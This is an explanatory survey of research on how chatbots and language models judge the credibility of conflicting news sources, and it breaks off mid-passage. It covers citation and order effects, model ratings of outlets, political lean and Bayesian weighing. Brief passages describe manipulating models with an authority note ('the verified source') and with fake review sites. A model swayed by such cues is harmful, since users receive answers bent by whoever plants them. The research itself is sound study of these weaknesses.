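# How language model agents judge the credibility of conflicting news sources

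## What does it mean for a language model to judge a source?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek run on these models, and they now search the web to answer many questions. The pages they find about the news often disagree. Suppose one outlet reports that an explosion has shut a refinery, while another says the refinery is running normally. The chatbot still has to answer, and it will often favour one account.

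Researchers borrow the term source credibility from the psychology of persuasion, where it means how far someone believes a report because of who issued it, apart from what it says. For a language model, "believes" is shorthand for a measurable effect in which attaching an outlet's name to a report changes the probability of one answer over another. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, take the view that models absorb human credibility preferences from training text, but that this does not give them preferences of their own in any deeper sense.

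Three kinds of source come up often in this research. A wire service is a news agency, such as Reuters, whose reports other outlets republish. State media are outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, and they range from editorially independent broadcasters to controlled ones. An anonymous channel is an account or messaging channel whose operator is not publicly known.

### From the report to the answer

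A language model's credibility prior is the trust it gives a source before weighing the report itself. This prior can first form during training, before the reported event has happened. Developers run a very large body of text through the model, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, come to store a good deal about the world, including what people have written about news outlets.

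Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) document the later steps in detail in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of the four chatbots named above, and also sent 1,000 identical prompts directly to each company's models. The first of these steps is deciding whether to search. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that skips the search answers from training alone, so the only outlets that can influence its answer are those that shaped its training text.

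If the model does search, it writes one or more queries and a search engine picks the pages. The list is short, about 14 links per query for ChatGPT and five for DeepSeek, and its contents differ by platform. Reddit and YouTube dominate the results that ChatGPT and Grok receive but are absent from Claude's, while Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site, is prominent only in DeepSeek's. The wording of the query has some influence, but most of this selection happens outside the language model, so an outlet can be excluded before the model sees its name.

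The system then places text from those pages in the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model draws on documents fetched for the question as well as what it learned in training. If an outlet's name remains after software reduces the page to text, the name can enter the context and directly affect the answer.

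The last stage is the written answer, whose citations are a poor guide to which sources influenced it. ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the links its searches returned, and Grok cited 1.8%. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers rested on pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. Amani and colleagues also found that cited pages came from higher-ranked domains than the search results as a whole. They describe those domains as more authoritative, but the ranking they used, Tranco, orders websites by popularity rather than authority.

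### When a ranking effect looks like a judgment

Some outlets get far more citations than others, but citation counts can be a poor measure of how much a model trusts each outlet, as Selvam and Ghosh (2026) show in *CITECHOICE*. They had a GPT-5.4 agent answer 129 everyday questions with live searches. It cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a result list and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. They then froze the transcripts, took 113 pairs of pages that both supported the same fact, swapped the two pages' positions, and had the model write the answer again. Moving a page above the other raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In 56 further pairs, the effect was 0.0 points.

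The two sets of figures come from different groups of pages, so subtracting one from the other isn't valid. Still, most of the 42-point gap probably reflects factors correlated with rank. Search engines put relevant and better pages first, and the agent's own queries produced the lists. A news outlet that a search engine usually ranks first will therefore collect citations even if its name has no effect on the model's choices.

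Those paired pages agreed with each other, and order seems to matter more when documents conflict. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models sets of documents that disagreed and estimated how much each document contributed to the response. In the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the first document supplied 69.0% of the total when the documents described different things under one name (an even split would have given it roughly 34%) and 35.0% when they took opposing views (against roughly 22%). Yang and colleagues call this pattern "implicit trust allocation". The term describes the effect well enough but could mislead about its cause, since the extra weight went to whichever document came first, regardless of who had issued it.

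It is also unsettled whether models favour earlier or later evidence. *MillStone* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Su and colleagues in which larger models favoured later evidence. Order still affects newer systems. *Tampered ML* (2026) pairs sound machine learning research with versions containing a planted flaw, and a model often picks the sound version in one order and the flawed version in the other. When the model picks correctly, its stated reasons usually identify the flaw, so it does judge the content, but the order can still change its choice.

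The standard precaution is to present every pair in both orders, as Schuster and colleagues do for all 7,440 of their conflicting pairs. Any preference for the first document then cancels out. What remains is a source preference, meaning a measured tendency to choose information from one source over the same or equally plausible information from another.

### The source and the message

A report can be believable because of who issued it or because of what it contains. A named witness, a dated photograph and a figure that fits other known figures all make a report more credible, whoever publishes it. Separating the effects of source and content takes some care, because ordinary news reports have both. Schuster and colleagues do it by inventing people, organisations and events, and changing a single detail, such as a date of birth, to another plausible value. Neither version is better supported,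 so if a model consistently favours one, the source label must be the reason.

More precise terms for credibility come from two articles that B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng published in 1999 on why people believe computers. One of them, *Credibility and Computing Technology*, treats credibility as a perception made up mainly of trustworthiness (whether the source seems honest and unbiased) and expertise (whether it seems knowledgeable). It also classifies credibility by origin. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions, such as that friends tell the truth and car salespeople are less honest. Reputed credibility rests on what third parties have reported, through prizes, titles or reviews. In experiments on models, the bare label "newspaper" or "government agency" tests presumed credibility, and a circulation figure or follower count tests reputed credibility.

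The other two types of credibility apply less neatly to models. Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, such as the look of a page, and something similar exists for models. When Selvam and Ghosh presented the same facts as plain prose and then with headings and lists, the second version received half a citation more per answer, though it was not clearly more likely to be cited at all. Experienced credibility comes from first-hand dealings over time. A reader who has followed an outlet for years knows which of its scoops held up. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so a report that proves false today won't affect how the model judges the outlet tomorrow unless the surrounding system keeps a record and supplies it.

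*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) is the classic demonstration that a name alone can change belief. Hovland and Weiss asked Yale history students for their opinions on four topics and their ratings of a long list of sources. Five days later, the students read a short article on each topic, with the same text but different authors or periodicals named at the end. One article, on whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine, was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of students rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% rated trustworthy.

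When the article was attributed to Oppenheimer, a net 36% of readers shifted their opinion towards its position. When it was attributed to *Pravda*, the net shift was zero. These groups were small (25 and 36 students), and the effect varied by topic. On the future of cinemas, a distrusted film-gossip columnist shifted opinion slightly more than *Fortune* magazine did. Across all four topics, the average net shift was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, scoring 3.36 and 3.26 out of 4 on a quiz, so distrust made them less likely to accept an article's conclusion without stopping them from reading it. In 14 of 16 comparisons, they also rated the identical article as less fair, or its conclusion as less justified, when it carried the less trusted name.

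Four weeks later, the gap had almost disappeared because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss attributed this to readers no longer connecting the content with its source. This is some reason to worry about chatbot answers that draw on pages without citing them, since readers never see the source.

Each student saw only one article per topic, so the experiment did not test rival reports against each other, although Schuster and colleagues group it with studies that did. Every article also carried a source's name, so the experiment could not show whether Oppenheimer's name raised belief or *Pravda*'s lowered it. A footnote recommends that future research include a neutral baseline, which is easy to do when studying models. Schuster and colleagues first record the probability of each answer with no sources named, then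 add the names and measure the change. They also conclude from the submarine case, where an individual outranked a newspaper, that no ranking by type of source will hold for every subject.

### Two kinds of knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between documents given to a model, which *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls an inter-context conflict, or between a document and what the model learned in training, which it calls a context-memory conflict. The paper adds a third kind, in which a model gives different answers to the same question when it is reworded. This kind matters less here because it involves no outside source. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses the same division. Some papers use other terms. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023), for example, calls a conflict between model and document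 "internal" and a conflict between documents "external".

News often produces context-memory conflicts because it reports events that happened after a model's training ended. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a prevalent cause, and Xu and colleagues add misinformation planted in the documents. A single question can involve both a conflict with memory and a conflict between sources. Suppose a wire service reports that an explosion has shut a refinery, an anonymous channel reports that the refinery is running, and the model's training text, a year old, describes a working refinery. The model's memory matches the channel's report only because it predates the explosion. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that the models of the time would accept coherent outside evidence against their memory, but leaned towards the evidence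 that matched it when they saw both sides. If a model answered that the refinery was running for this reason, an experimenter who looked only at the answer might conclude that the model trusted anonymous channels. This is one reason Schuster and colleagues use invented facts, about which no model has any memory.

### A standard for weighing reports

To say that a model weighs sources badly, one needs an account of weighing them well. Probability theory supplies it in the form of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. Each report has a likelihood ratio:

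likelihood ratio = P(this report appears, if the claim is true) ÷ P(this report appears, if the claim is false)

For independent reports, the rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × …

Two reports are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, the appearance of one doesn't change how likely the other is. A newspaper that only reprints the wire story therefore adds no new factor.

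Suppose the prior odds that the explosion shut the refinery are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the wire service would report a shutdown 60% of the time if the refinery had shut and 10% of the time if it had not, a ratio of 6. The anonymous channel would post "running normally" 20% of the time if the refinery had shut and 40% of the time if it had not, a ratio of ½. The posterior odds are then 1 × 6 × ½ = 3, or 3 to 1, and the probability that the refinery shut is 75%. If the prior odds were 1 to 9 because refineries seldom shut, the same two reports would give posterior odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

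A credibility prior is an expectation of how closely an outlet's reports track the truth. It enters through the likelihood ratio, while the prior odds are the odds of the claim before the report. The expectation should vary with what the outlet is reporting, so a single trust score per outlet is not enough. If a government outlet would deny damage to a refinery whether or not there was any, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and its denial is almost no evidence either way. The ratio could be very high if the same outlet admits the damage, against its government's interest.

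By this standard, a model can side with the more reliable source without being biased. It can prefer the wire service to the channel in every dispute of this kind, as long as the ratios are right and its answer reflects the doubt that remains at 75%. The preference becomes an error when the weight the model gives an outlet doesn't match the outlet's actual reliability on the subject. If the two ratios in the example were swapped, so that the channel got the 6 and the wire service the 2, the probability would fall from 75% to 25%. *Credibility and Computing Technology* calls believing what is not credible the gullibility error, and rejecting what is credible the incredulity error. It is also an error to let an outlet's name override strong evidence inside the report, or to weight reports by the order of the pages, which on its own is not evidence about the refinery.

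Measuring a preference is therefore easier than showing that it is wrong. *Whose Facts Win?* uses fictional outlets, which have no record of accuracy. Schuster and colleagues say they describe preferences without prescribing any, because no ranking of sources is perfect in every context. They regard trust in institutions as generally good, but note that special interests can capture institutions and that a marginalised individual is sometimes the better witness. To show that a preference is mistaken, a researcher needs real outlets with known records, or events whose outcome has since become clear.

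## How do models rate news outlets when asked directly?

The simplest way to measure a model's credibility prior is to name an outlet and ask for a rating. The largest audit of this kind is Yang and Menczer's *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), whose current version covers models from 2024. Yang and Menczer gave each model only a site's web address and asked for a score from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high), or −1 if the model did not know the site. For *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues supplied the text of each outlet's homepage and asked whether the outlet was reliable or unreliable.

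Two smaller studies go beyond the English-language press. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, asked nine models Yang and Menczer's question about the 20 most popular outlets in Bangladesh. Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, covered 27 American and 20 German outlets and compared the models with both experts and political camps. In the table, "8B" means eight billion parameters, and MBFC is Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. NewsGuard is a company that also rates them.

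| Study | Models tested | Outlets | Human standard | Agreement with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Menczer | Nine from 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | 7,523 | Six rating lists combined | Average rank correlation 0.50 |
| Loru and colleagues | Six from 2024–25: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 (405B) and Llama 4 Maverick | 2,286 | NewsGuard, plus MBFC for 916 outlets | 85–97% of unreliable outlets identified, but as few as 65% of reliable ones |
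| Prama and Islam | Nine from 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B), Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Flash 8B and Pro | 20 | 32 survey respondents from journalism and media studies | Average correlation 0.45 |
| Neves and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B (2023), Llama 3.3 70B (2024), GPT-OSS 120B (2025) | 47 | MBFC | Rank correlations 0.80–0.93 |

None of the four studies includes a model released in 2026, so these figures describe systems one to three years old. The figures also describe models' answers to direct questions, which may differ from their behaviour when reports conflict. Schuster and colleagues test that behaviour.

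### Unfamiliar outlets

All nine models that Yang and Menczer tested gave Reuters at least 0.9. The models were less likely to rate less popular outlets, and within each company's family, the larger models returned −1 (no rating) more often. Only 3,077 of the outlets, or 40.9%, received ratings from all nine models.

A model should return −1 when it has no information, but the smaller models did so too rarely. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 outlets by hand and found that smaller models made more obvious errors, such as confusing one organisation with another. For example, five models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's and scored it between 0.8 and 1. A sixth, o1-mini, attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and gave it 0.7. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash returned −1.

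Such mistakes matter most in a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that searches return whatever anyone has published. Models often have no information about the outlets that appear in these searches. Where the models did give ratings, though, Yang and Menczer found no clear link between an outlet's popularity and how well the ratings matched the experts'.

### What a correlation of 0.5 means

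Yang and Menczer used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which compares the order in which two raters place the same outlets. If no outlets tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outlets and d is the difference between an outlet's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1.

If a model's ranking of outlets has a correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ranking, the two rankings will put two randomly chosen outlets in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This assumes that the ranks are related in the way a bivariate normal distribution implies. The model's ratings are therefore informative, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two particular outlets.

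The correlation also doesn't show whether a model's scores are too high or too low overall. A model that rated every outlet 0.2 too high could still have a correlation of 1. It doesn't show which outlets account for the disagreements either. Loru and colleagues' results suggest that many involve outlets of medium credibility. The models they tested often matched MBFC on more than 90% of the outlets it rates as high or low in credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium ones unreliable. Part of this comes from the study's design, which offered only "reliable" and "unreliable" as choices, so neither answer was correct for a medium outlet.

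The choice of outlets also affects agreement with experts. Neves and colleagues found much closer agreement, at 0.80–0.84 for American outlets and 0.86–0.93 for German ones, perhaps because most of their 47 outlets are well known, such as the BBC, Fox News and *Der Spiegel*. They also gave the models MBFC's own scale and averaged many answers per outlet, which reduces noise.

A less flattering explanation is that the models had seen the expert ratings in training. Neves and colleagues searched the models' written reasons for the names of the rating organisations used in the study, and found them in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's reasons and 0.04% of Llama's. They conclude that both models saw the ratings in training, which goes slightly further than the evidence, since a model can learn an organisation's name without learning its ratings. But the worry is reasonable, because a model that had memorised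 MBFC's ratings would score well on this test and might still do badly on outlets MBFC has never rated. Mixtral named no rating organisation and had the highest correlation of the three for American outlets, though it could have learned the ratings without naming their source.

The Bangladeshi figure of 0.45 looks close to Yang and Menczer's but is far less certain. A single correlation of that size across 20 outlets has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.75, which is too wide to show whether models are better or worse at rating Bangladeshi outlets than American ones.

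### Why the models agree with each other

The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. Yang and Menczer's average correlation between models was 0.79, and Prama and Islam's was 0.72. (An earlier version of Yang and Menczer's paper gave 0.81 between models and 0.59 with experts, and both sets of figures are in circulation.)

The models' ratings correlate with each other at 0.79, much more than their shared agreement with the experts would explain. If nine raters each correlated at 0.50 with the experts and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.25 (0.50 × 0.50). Averaging nine such raters would raise the correlation with the experts to about 0.87, but averaging nine that correlate with each other at 0.79 raises it only to about 0.55. A second or third model's opinion of an outlet therefore does little to confirm the first.

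Yang and Menczer suggest that the common factor is training text. They hypothesize that a model condenses the descriptions of an outlet in its training data, and companies train on many of the same documents. The models' explanations fit this idea, as eight of the nine called Reuters "well-established". GPT-3.5, an older model that Yang and Menczer tested separately, also reached 0.50 with the experts, so more capable models had brought no obvious gain. This would make sense if the training text limited agreement with the experts, but the limit could equally lie in the human ratings.

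This is still a hypothesis, because Yang and Menczer did not examine training data. Shared text does not necessarily lead to shared errors, since it could contain accurate information about outlets that the experts missed. But it does create a shared weakness, and Yang and Menczer warn that someone could set up fake review sites to influence future models' ratings.

### Names, words and reasons

Loru and colleagues asked each model for keywords explaining its verdict and for the words on the homepage that led to it. For reliable outlets, the models gave terms about neutrality and transparency, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often cited "local news". For unreliable outlets, the words taken from the homepage included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Keywords that only summarised the homepage differed much less between the two groups, which suggests that both covered similar subjects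 but in different ways.

Loru and colleagues argue from this that models may rely on word associations where a human expert would apply standards. The keywords are weak evidence for that, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. A direct test would be to change the words on a page and check whether the verdict changes.

When the models were given only an outlet's web address and not its homepage, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The F1 score penalises both false alarms and misses, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The models could thus reach most of their agreement with NewsGuard from the address alone.

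Loru and colleagues also had 50 Italian speakers and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Each chose and ranked five criteria out of six, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the small sample of 27 Italian outlets that both groups assessed, the agents' verdicts were closer to those of NewsGuard's professional raters than the volunteers' were. The agents rated unreliable every outlet that NewsGuard does, but also many that it calls reliable, while the volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups put factual accuracy first, but the agents usually placed transparency about ownership in their top three, while the volunteers often put it last or left it out.

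### Political lean and assigned roles

To test for political bias, Yang and Menczer used 2,683 outlets whose political leaning had been scored by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. They subtracted the expert rating from each model's rating and compared the differences for left- and right-leaning outlets. With no role assigned, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning outlets more than the experts did. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no significant bias.

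Adding one sentence to the prompt to give the models a political identity changed which outlets they favoured. When told that they identified as a Republican, all nine models favoured right-leaning outlets. As Democrats, all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones. As Independents, five showed no significant lean and four still leaned left, and the ratings matched the experts' better than those given with no role. Averaging the Democratic and Republican ratings usually matched the experts better than either set alone, but did little better than the Independent role. The score a model gives an outlet therefore depends partly on the political identity the prompt assigns, which matters for chatbots that adapt to their users' views.

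Loru and colleagues also found that, among outlets NewsGuard rates reliable, all six models wrongly rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than others. They attribute this to training text in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together. A model may therefore mark down sound conservative journalism that uses some of the same vocabulary. They did not test this explanation.

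Neves and colleagues propose another explanation, that models look left-leaning because they follow the experts. They compared credibility ratings of the American outlets with a 2025 YouGov poll of 2,211 adults. The models' ratings correlated with Democrats' trust at 0.36 to 0.44 and with Republicans' at −0.24 to −0.01. The gap between parties was wider for MBFC's ratings, which correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust and −0.47 with Republicans'. In Germany the pattern was less regular, and Llama's ratings were slightly closer to the views of liberal-right respondents than to those of liberal-left ones.

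Following the experts can't fully explain the left lean, at least for the 2024 models. Seven models still leaned left after Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert ratings. Neither study shows whether this lean affects which articles a model selects.

The evidence that models favour one Bangladeshi party's outlets is weak. Prama and Islam report that models gave outlets aligned with the Awami League about 1.5 times the credibility of those aligned with its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. But their human respondents classed 19 of the 20 outlets as independent, so the comparison depends on party labels that the models assigned. If a model rated the best-known newspapers as more credible and also labelled them as aligned with the Awami League, the same gap would appear even if the model didn't favour the party.

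### The dispute over the human ratings

All these results depend on the human ratings used as the standard. NewsGuard scores outlets from 0 to 100 on their journalistic practices and counts anything below 60 as untrustworthy, according to *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025). MBFC's reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories per outlet, consult independent fact checks, and grade factual reporting on a six-point scale. These methods favour outlets that behave professionally, but they don't directly measure how often an outlet's reports on a given subject prove true, which is what the likelihood ratio requires. For example, a newspaper could disclose its owners and correct its mistakes but still be unreliable on whether a refinery has shut.

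The main defence of the ratings is that they agree with each other. The combined list that Yang and Menczer used comes from earlier research that compared six sets of ratings and found them highly consistent. Neves and colleagues cite further work in which swapping one list for another made only a limited difference to a study's results. This agreement makes it less likely that careless or eccentric raters distorted the ratings, but raters who share professional norms can also share blind spots, which is the same weakness that agreement among models has.

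Critics object that some of MBFC's judgments are subjective and that its idea of left and right is American. Neves and colleagues accept that this American view makes MBFC a doubtful standard for Germany, which has several major parties. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, describes MBFC as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats a match with MBFC as agreement with one professional standard. It seems right to read the correlations in the other studies the same way.

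A Republican critic could read the −0.47 rank correlation as a sign that the experts are partisan, and a defender of MBFC could read it as a sign that Republicans trust less accurate outlets. The correlation is compatible with both readings. Deciding between them would require checking the outlets' reports against what actually happened, which none of these studies did.

The human ratings used as the standard in the Bangladesh study may be its weakest part. Prama and Islam call their 32 respondents experts but elsewhere describe them as students, and most were aged 18 to 29. For six of the 20 outlets, more than half of the respondents said they did not know the outlet. One of those six, *Dainik Amader Shomoy*, still received a perfect score of 1.0 because the average included only the minority who rated it.

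## Which kinds of source do models believe when reports conflict?

Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two reports, which the rating studies had not done. They tested 13 models with public parameters, all from 2024 or early 2025: Qwen2.5 (four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (three, from 7 to 32 billion), Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (three, from 3 to 70 billion) and Gemma 3 (three, from 4 to 27 billion).

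### Invented facts and invented sources

The facts come from NeoQA, an existing dataset of fictional entities such as people, buildings, organisations and events, each with a table of attributes. Schuster and colleagues took 373 of these entities and altered one attribute at a time. They moved a date of birth by up to a year, scaled a budget by up to 20%, or swapped one fictional nationality for another. One of the researchers then checked the altered values by hand and deleted implausible ones, such as a child who was married. This left 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. When the tables named no source, the models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so they had little preference for either version.

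The sources are also fictional. Examples include a government source called "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", a newspaper called the "Hearthview District Daily Sun", and a social media user with the handle @GrantedMortal7505. The named people have common American first names and surnames, excluding any combination that has a Wikipedia page. Inventing a newspaper's name avoids bringing in whatever the training text contains about a real paper's politics, readers and past mistakes, leaving little beyond the fact that the source is a newspaper. Models may judge real governments and newspapers quite differently, and only experiments with real sources can show whether they do.

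Each prompt shows the model two tables about the same entity, identical except for one value, followed by a question with two possible answers. Using tables prevents one source from sounding more authoritative than the other. Every pair appears in both orders because many of the models strongly favour either the first table or the second.

### Measuring a preference

Schuster and colleagues don't have the model write out an answer. They read the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters A and B, rescale them to add up to 1, and compare two versions of the prompt:

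source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a civil registry and a social media user give different dates of birth for the same woman. A model gives the registry's date a probability of 0.50 when no sources are named and 0.62 when they are. The source preference is the difference, 0.12 in favour of the registry.

The order of the tables may move a model's starting probability far from 0.50. For example, a model that favours whichever table comes first might give the registry's date a probability of 0.70 when its table is first and 0.30 when it is second. If naming the sources raises these figures to 0.80 and 0.44, the increases are 0.10 and 0.14, and their average is again 0.12. Models with a stronger order effect tended to show weaker source preferences (a rank correlation of −0.4), so the measured preferences may be too low.

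The size of a preference is harder to interpret than its direction, because the same change in probability can reflect different strengths of evidence depending on the starting point. A rise from 0.50 to 0.62 moves the odds from 1 to about 1.6, so the model is treating the two names together as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6. A rise from 0.85 to 0.97 is also 12 points, but it requires a likelihood ratio of 5.7.

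### Institutions above individuals

All 13 models preferred a table with any of the four kinds of source to one labeled "No source available". When both tables had sources, the combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and individuals (named people and social media users) last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual.

The rankings were also transitive, so a model that preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals always preferred governments to individuals. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.74 across the 13 models. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.72 between pairs of models.

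A model can rank sources consistently even when the differences between them are small. Gemma 3 4B preferred a government over no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4. For that model, having a source at all mattered much more than what kind of source it was. The ranking is also fragile, since showing a social media user's table twice was enough to reverse it.

Schuster and colleagues got the same combined ranking when they changed the answer labels, reworded the instructions, or stopped mentioning sources in the instructions. In the last test, where they also removed the label "No source available", the models' preference for institutions over unattributed tables was weaker, and naming an individual no longer had a consistent effect. Some of the apparent trust in named sources may therefore be a reaction to that label, which reads somewhat like a warning.

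Within each kind of source, the models preferred the more popular ones. All of them favoured newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check that the models weren't just responding to large numbers, Schuster and colleagues replaced "circulation" with "Article ID" and kept the figures, and the preference disappeared. Relying on popularity is a weakness, because it is a doubtful guide to accuracy and anyone can type a false follower count into a web page.

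Personal characteristics had much weaker effects. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, older people and women, as well as newspapers from the same place as the entity in question. In some studies, human readers found male sources more credible, so the models don't reproduce every human bias. Whether a username looked like a real name had no consistent effect.

### Stated and behavioural preferences

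Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any conflicting tables. They used 20 phrasings of the question and 2,000 prompts for each contrast, such as government against newspaper or high circulation against low. With 15 contrasts and 13 models, this gave 195 cases in which to compare the preference a model states with the one it shows when it has to settle a conflict.

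In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38 cases, about one in five, the two were statistically significant in opposite directions. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B favoured younger people over older ones when settling conflicts, but chose older people when asked who was more credible. In most of these reversals, the model's behaviour was unusual but its stated preference matched the other models. Across all the contrasts, agreement between models (Kendall's W) was 0.59 for behaviour and 0.77 for stated preferences.

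This is a reason to be cautious about the rating studies. If direct questions draw out more conventional answers than a model's behaviour would suggest, the 0.79 correlation that Yang and Menczer found between models may overstate how similarly those models would treat conflicting reports. The comparison is loose because Yang and Menczer asked models to score real outlets.

### Few models decline to answer

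When two conflicting tables name no source, nothing in them shows which value is correct, so the sensible response is that the question can't be answered. Schuster and colleagues offered this as a third option, but eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%, with or without sources, and two OLMo 2 models gave it 0.2%. The highest was 59.4%, from Qwen2.5 32B with no sources named. Larger models were generally more likely to abstain, but OLMo 2 32B was one of the two at 0.2%.

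Naming the sources raised the probability of abstaining in eight of the 13 models, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in two. Most of the increases were under one percentage point, but those in Qwen2.5 14B and 72B were about ten. If anything, naming the sources should make abstaining less attractive, because a source's identity is at least some evidence. Even with the option to abstain, 11 of the 13 models still produced the original ranking of sources.

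Training a model to reason at length before answering may not help with this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, such as those that rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average.

When sources disagree, a chatbot can report the disagreement and name who is on each side, which is better than refusing to answer. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that the best response depends on why the sources disagree. If one page is out of date, the model should follow the newer one. If experts hold opposing opinions, it should summarise both neutrally, and if one page is wrong, it should ignore that page. Models often failed to choose the right response for the type of conflict, but they did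 considerably better when prompted to identify the type first.

Cattan and colleagues' annotators read the top Google results for 458 questions and found 115 conflicts of opinion, 62 conflicts caused by outdated pages and only five caused by misinformation. The questions were chosen because they were likely to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't describe ordinary searches. They do suggest that the fictional date-of-birth disputes, though a clean test, involve a kind of plain factual clash that is unusual in search results.

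The experiment was also limited because the models picked answers without reasoning step by step or writing in their own words. The prompts were all in English, with names modelled on American ones, and Schuster and colleagues expect that other languages could produce a different ranking. Research on newer models relaxes some of these limits, but the experiments below don't repeat the comparison of governments, newspapers and individuals.

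### When the style of a text stands in for its source

An early study, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023), varied the style of a text instead of naming its source. It presented false statements, such as that water is highly toxic, as tweets, blog posts, news reports and research papers. ChatGPT, Alpaca and Vicuna then answered related questions with one of these texts in the prompt. ChatGPT's accuracy on direct questions fell from over 95% to 32.9%. All three models were least accurate when the text was written as a research paper, followed by a news report, a blog post and a tweet.

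With only four styles, that exact order would occur by chance once in 24 tries, so the result for any single model is weaker evidence than it looks. A research paper also probably gives more supporting detail than a tweet, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the apparent source. The models were comparing a text with what they had learned in training, not with a second source.

More recent models still give way in this kind of conflict. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of answers that were correct without it. The seven affected models included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The note is a stronger push than a newspaper's name, because "verified" implies that the answer has been checked.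 In each of the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers of any wording, and the "verified" note changed the most.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) separated the effect of an authoritative style from that of sound content, this time with several conflicting sources. They showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and asked each model for a single estimate. One source was an analyst, whose messages ranged from a bare claim to a full description of methods with statistics, some of which were impossible. In one version, the analyst surveyed 2,400 customers and reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, when a sample of that size gives an interval roughly 3.5 to 4 points wide.

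They measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

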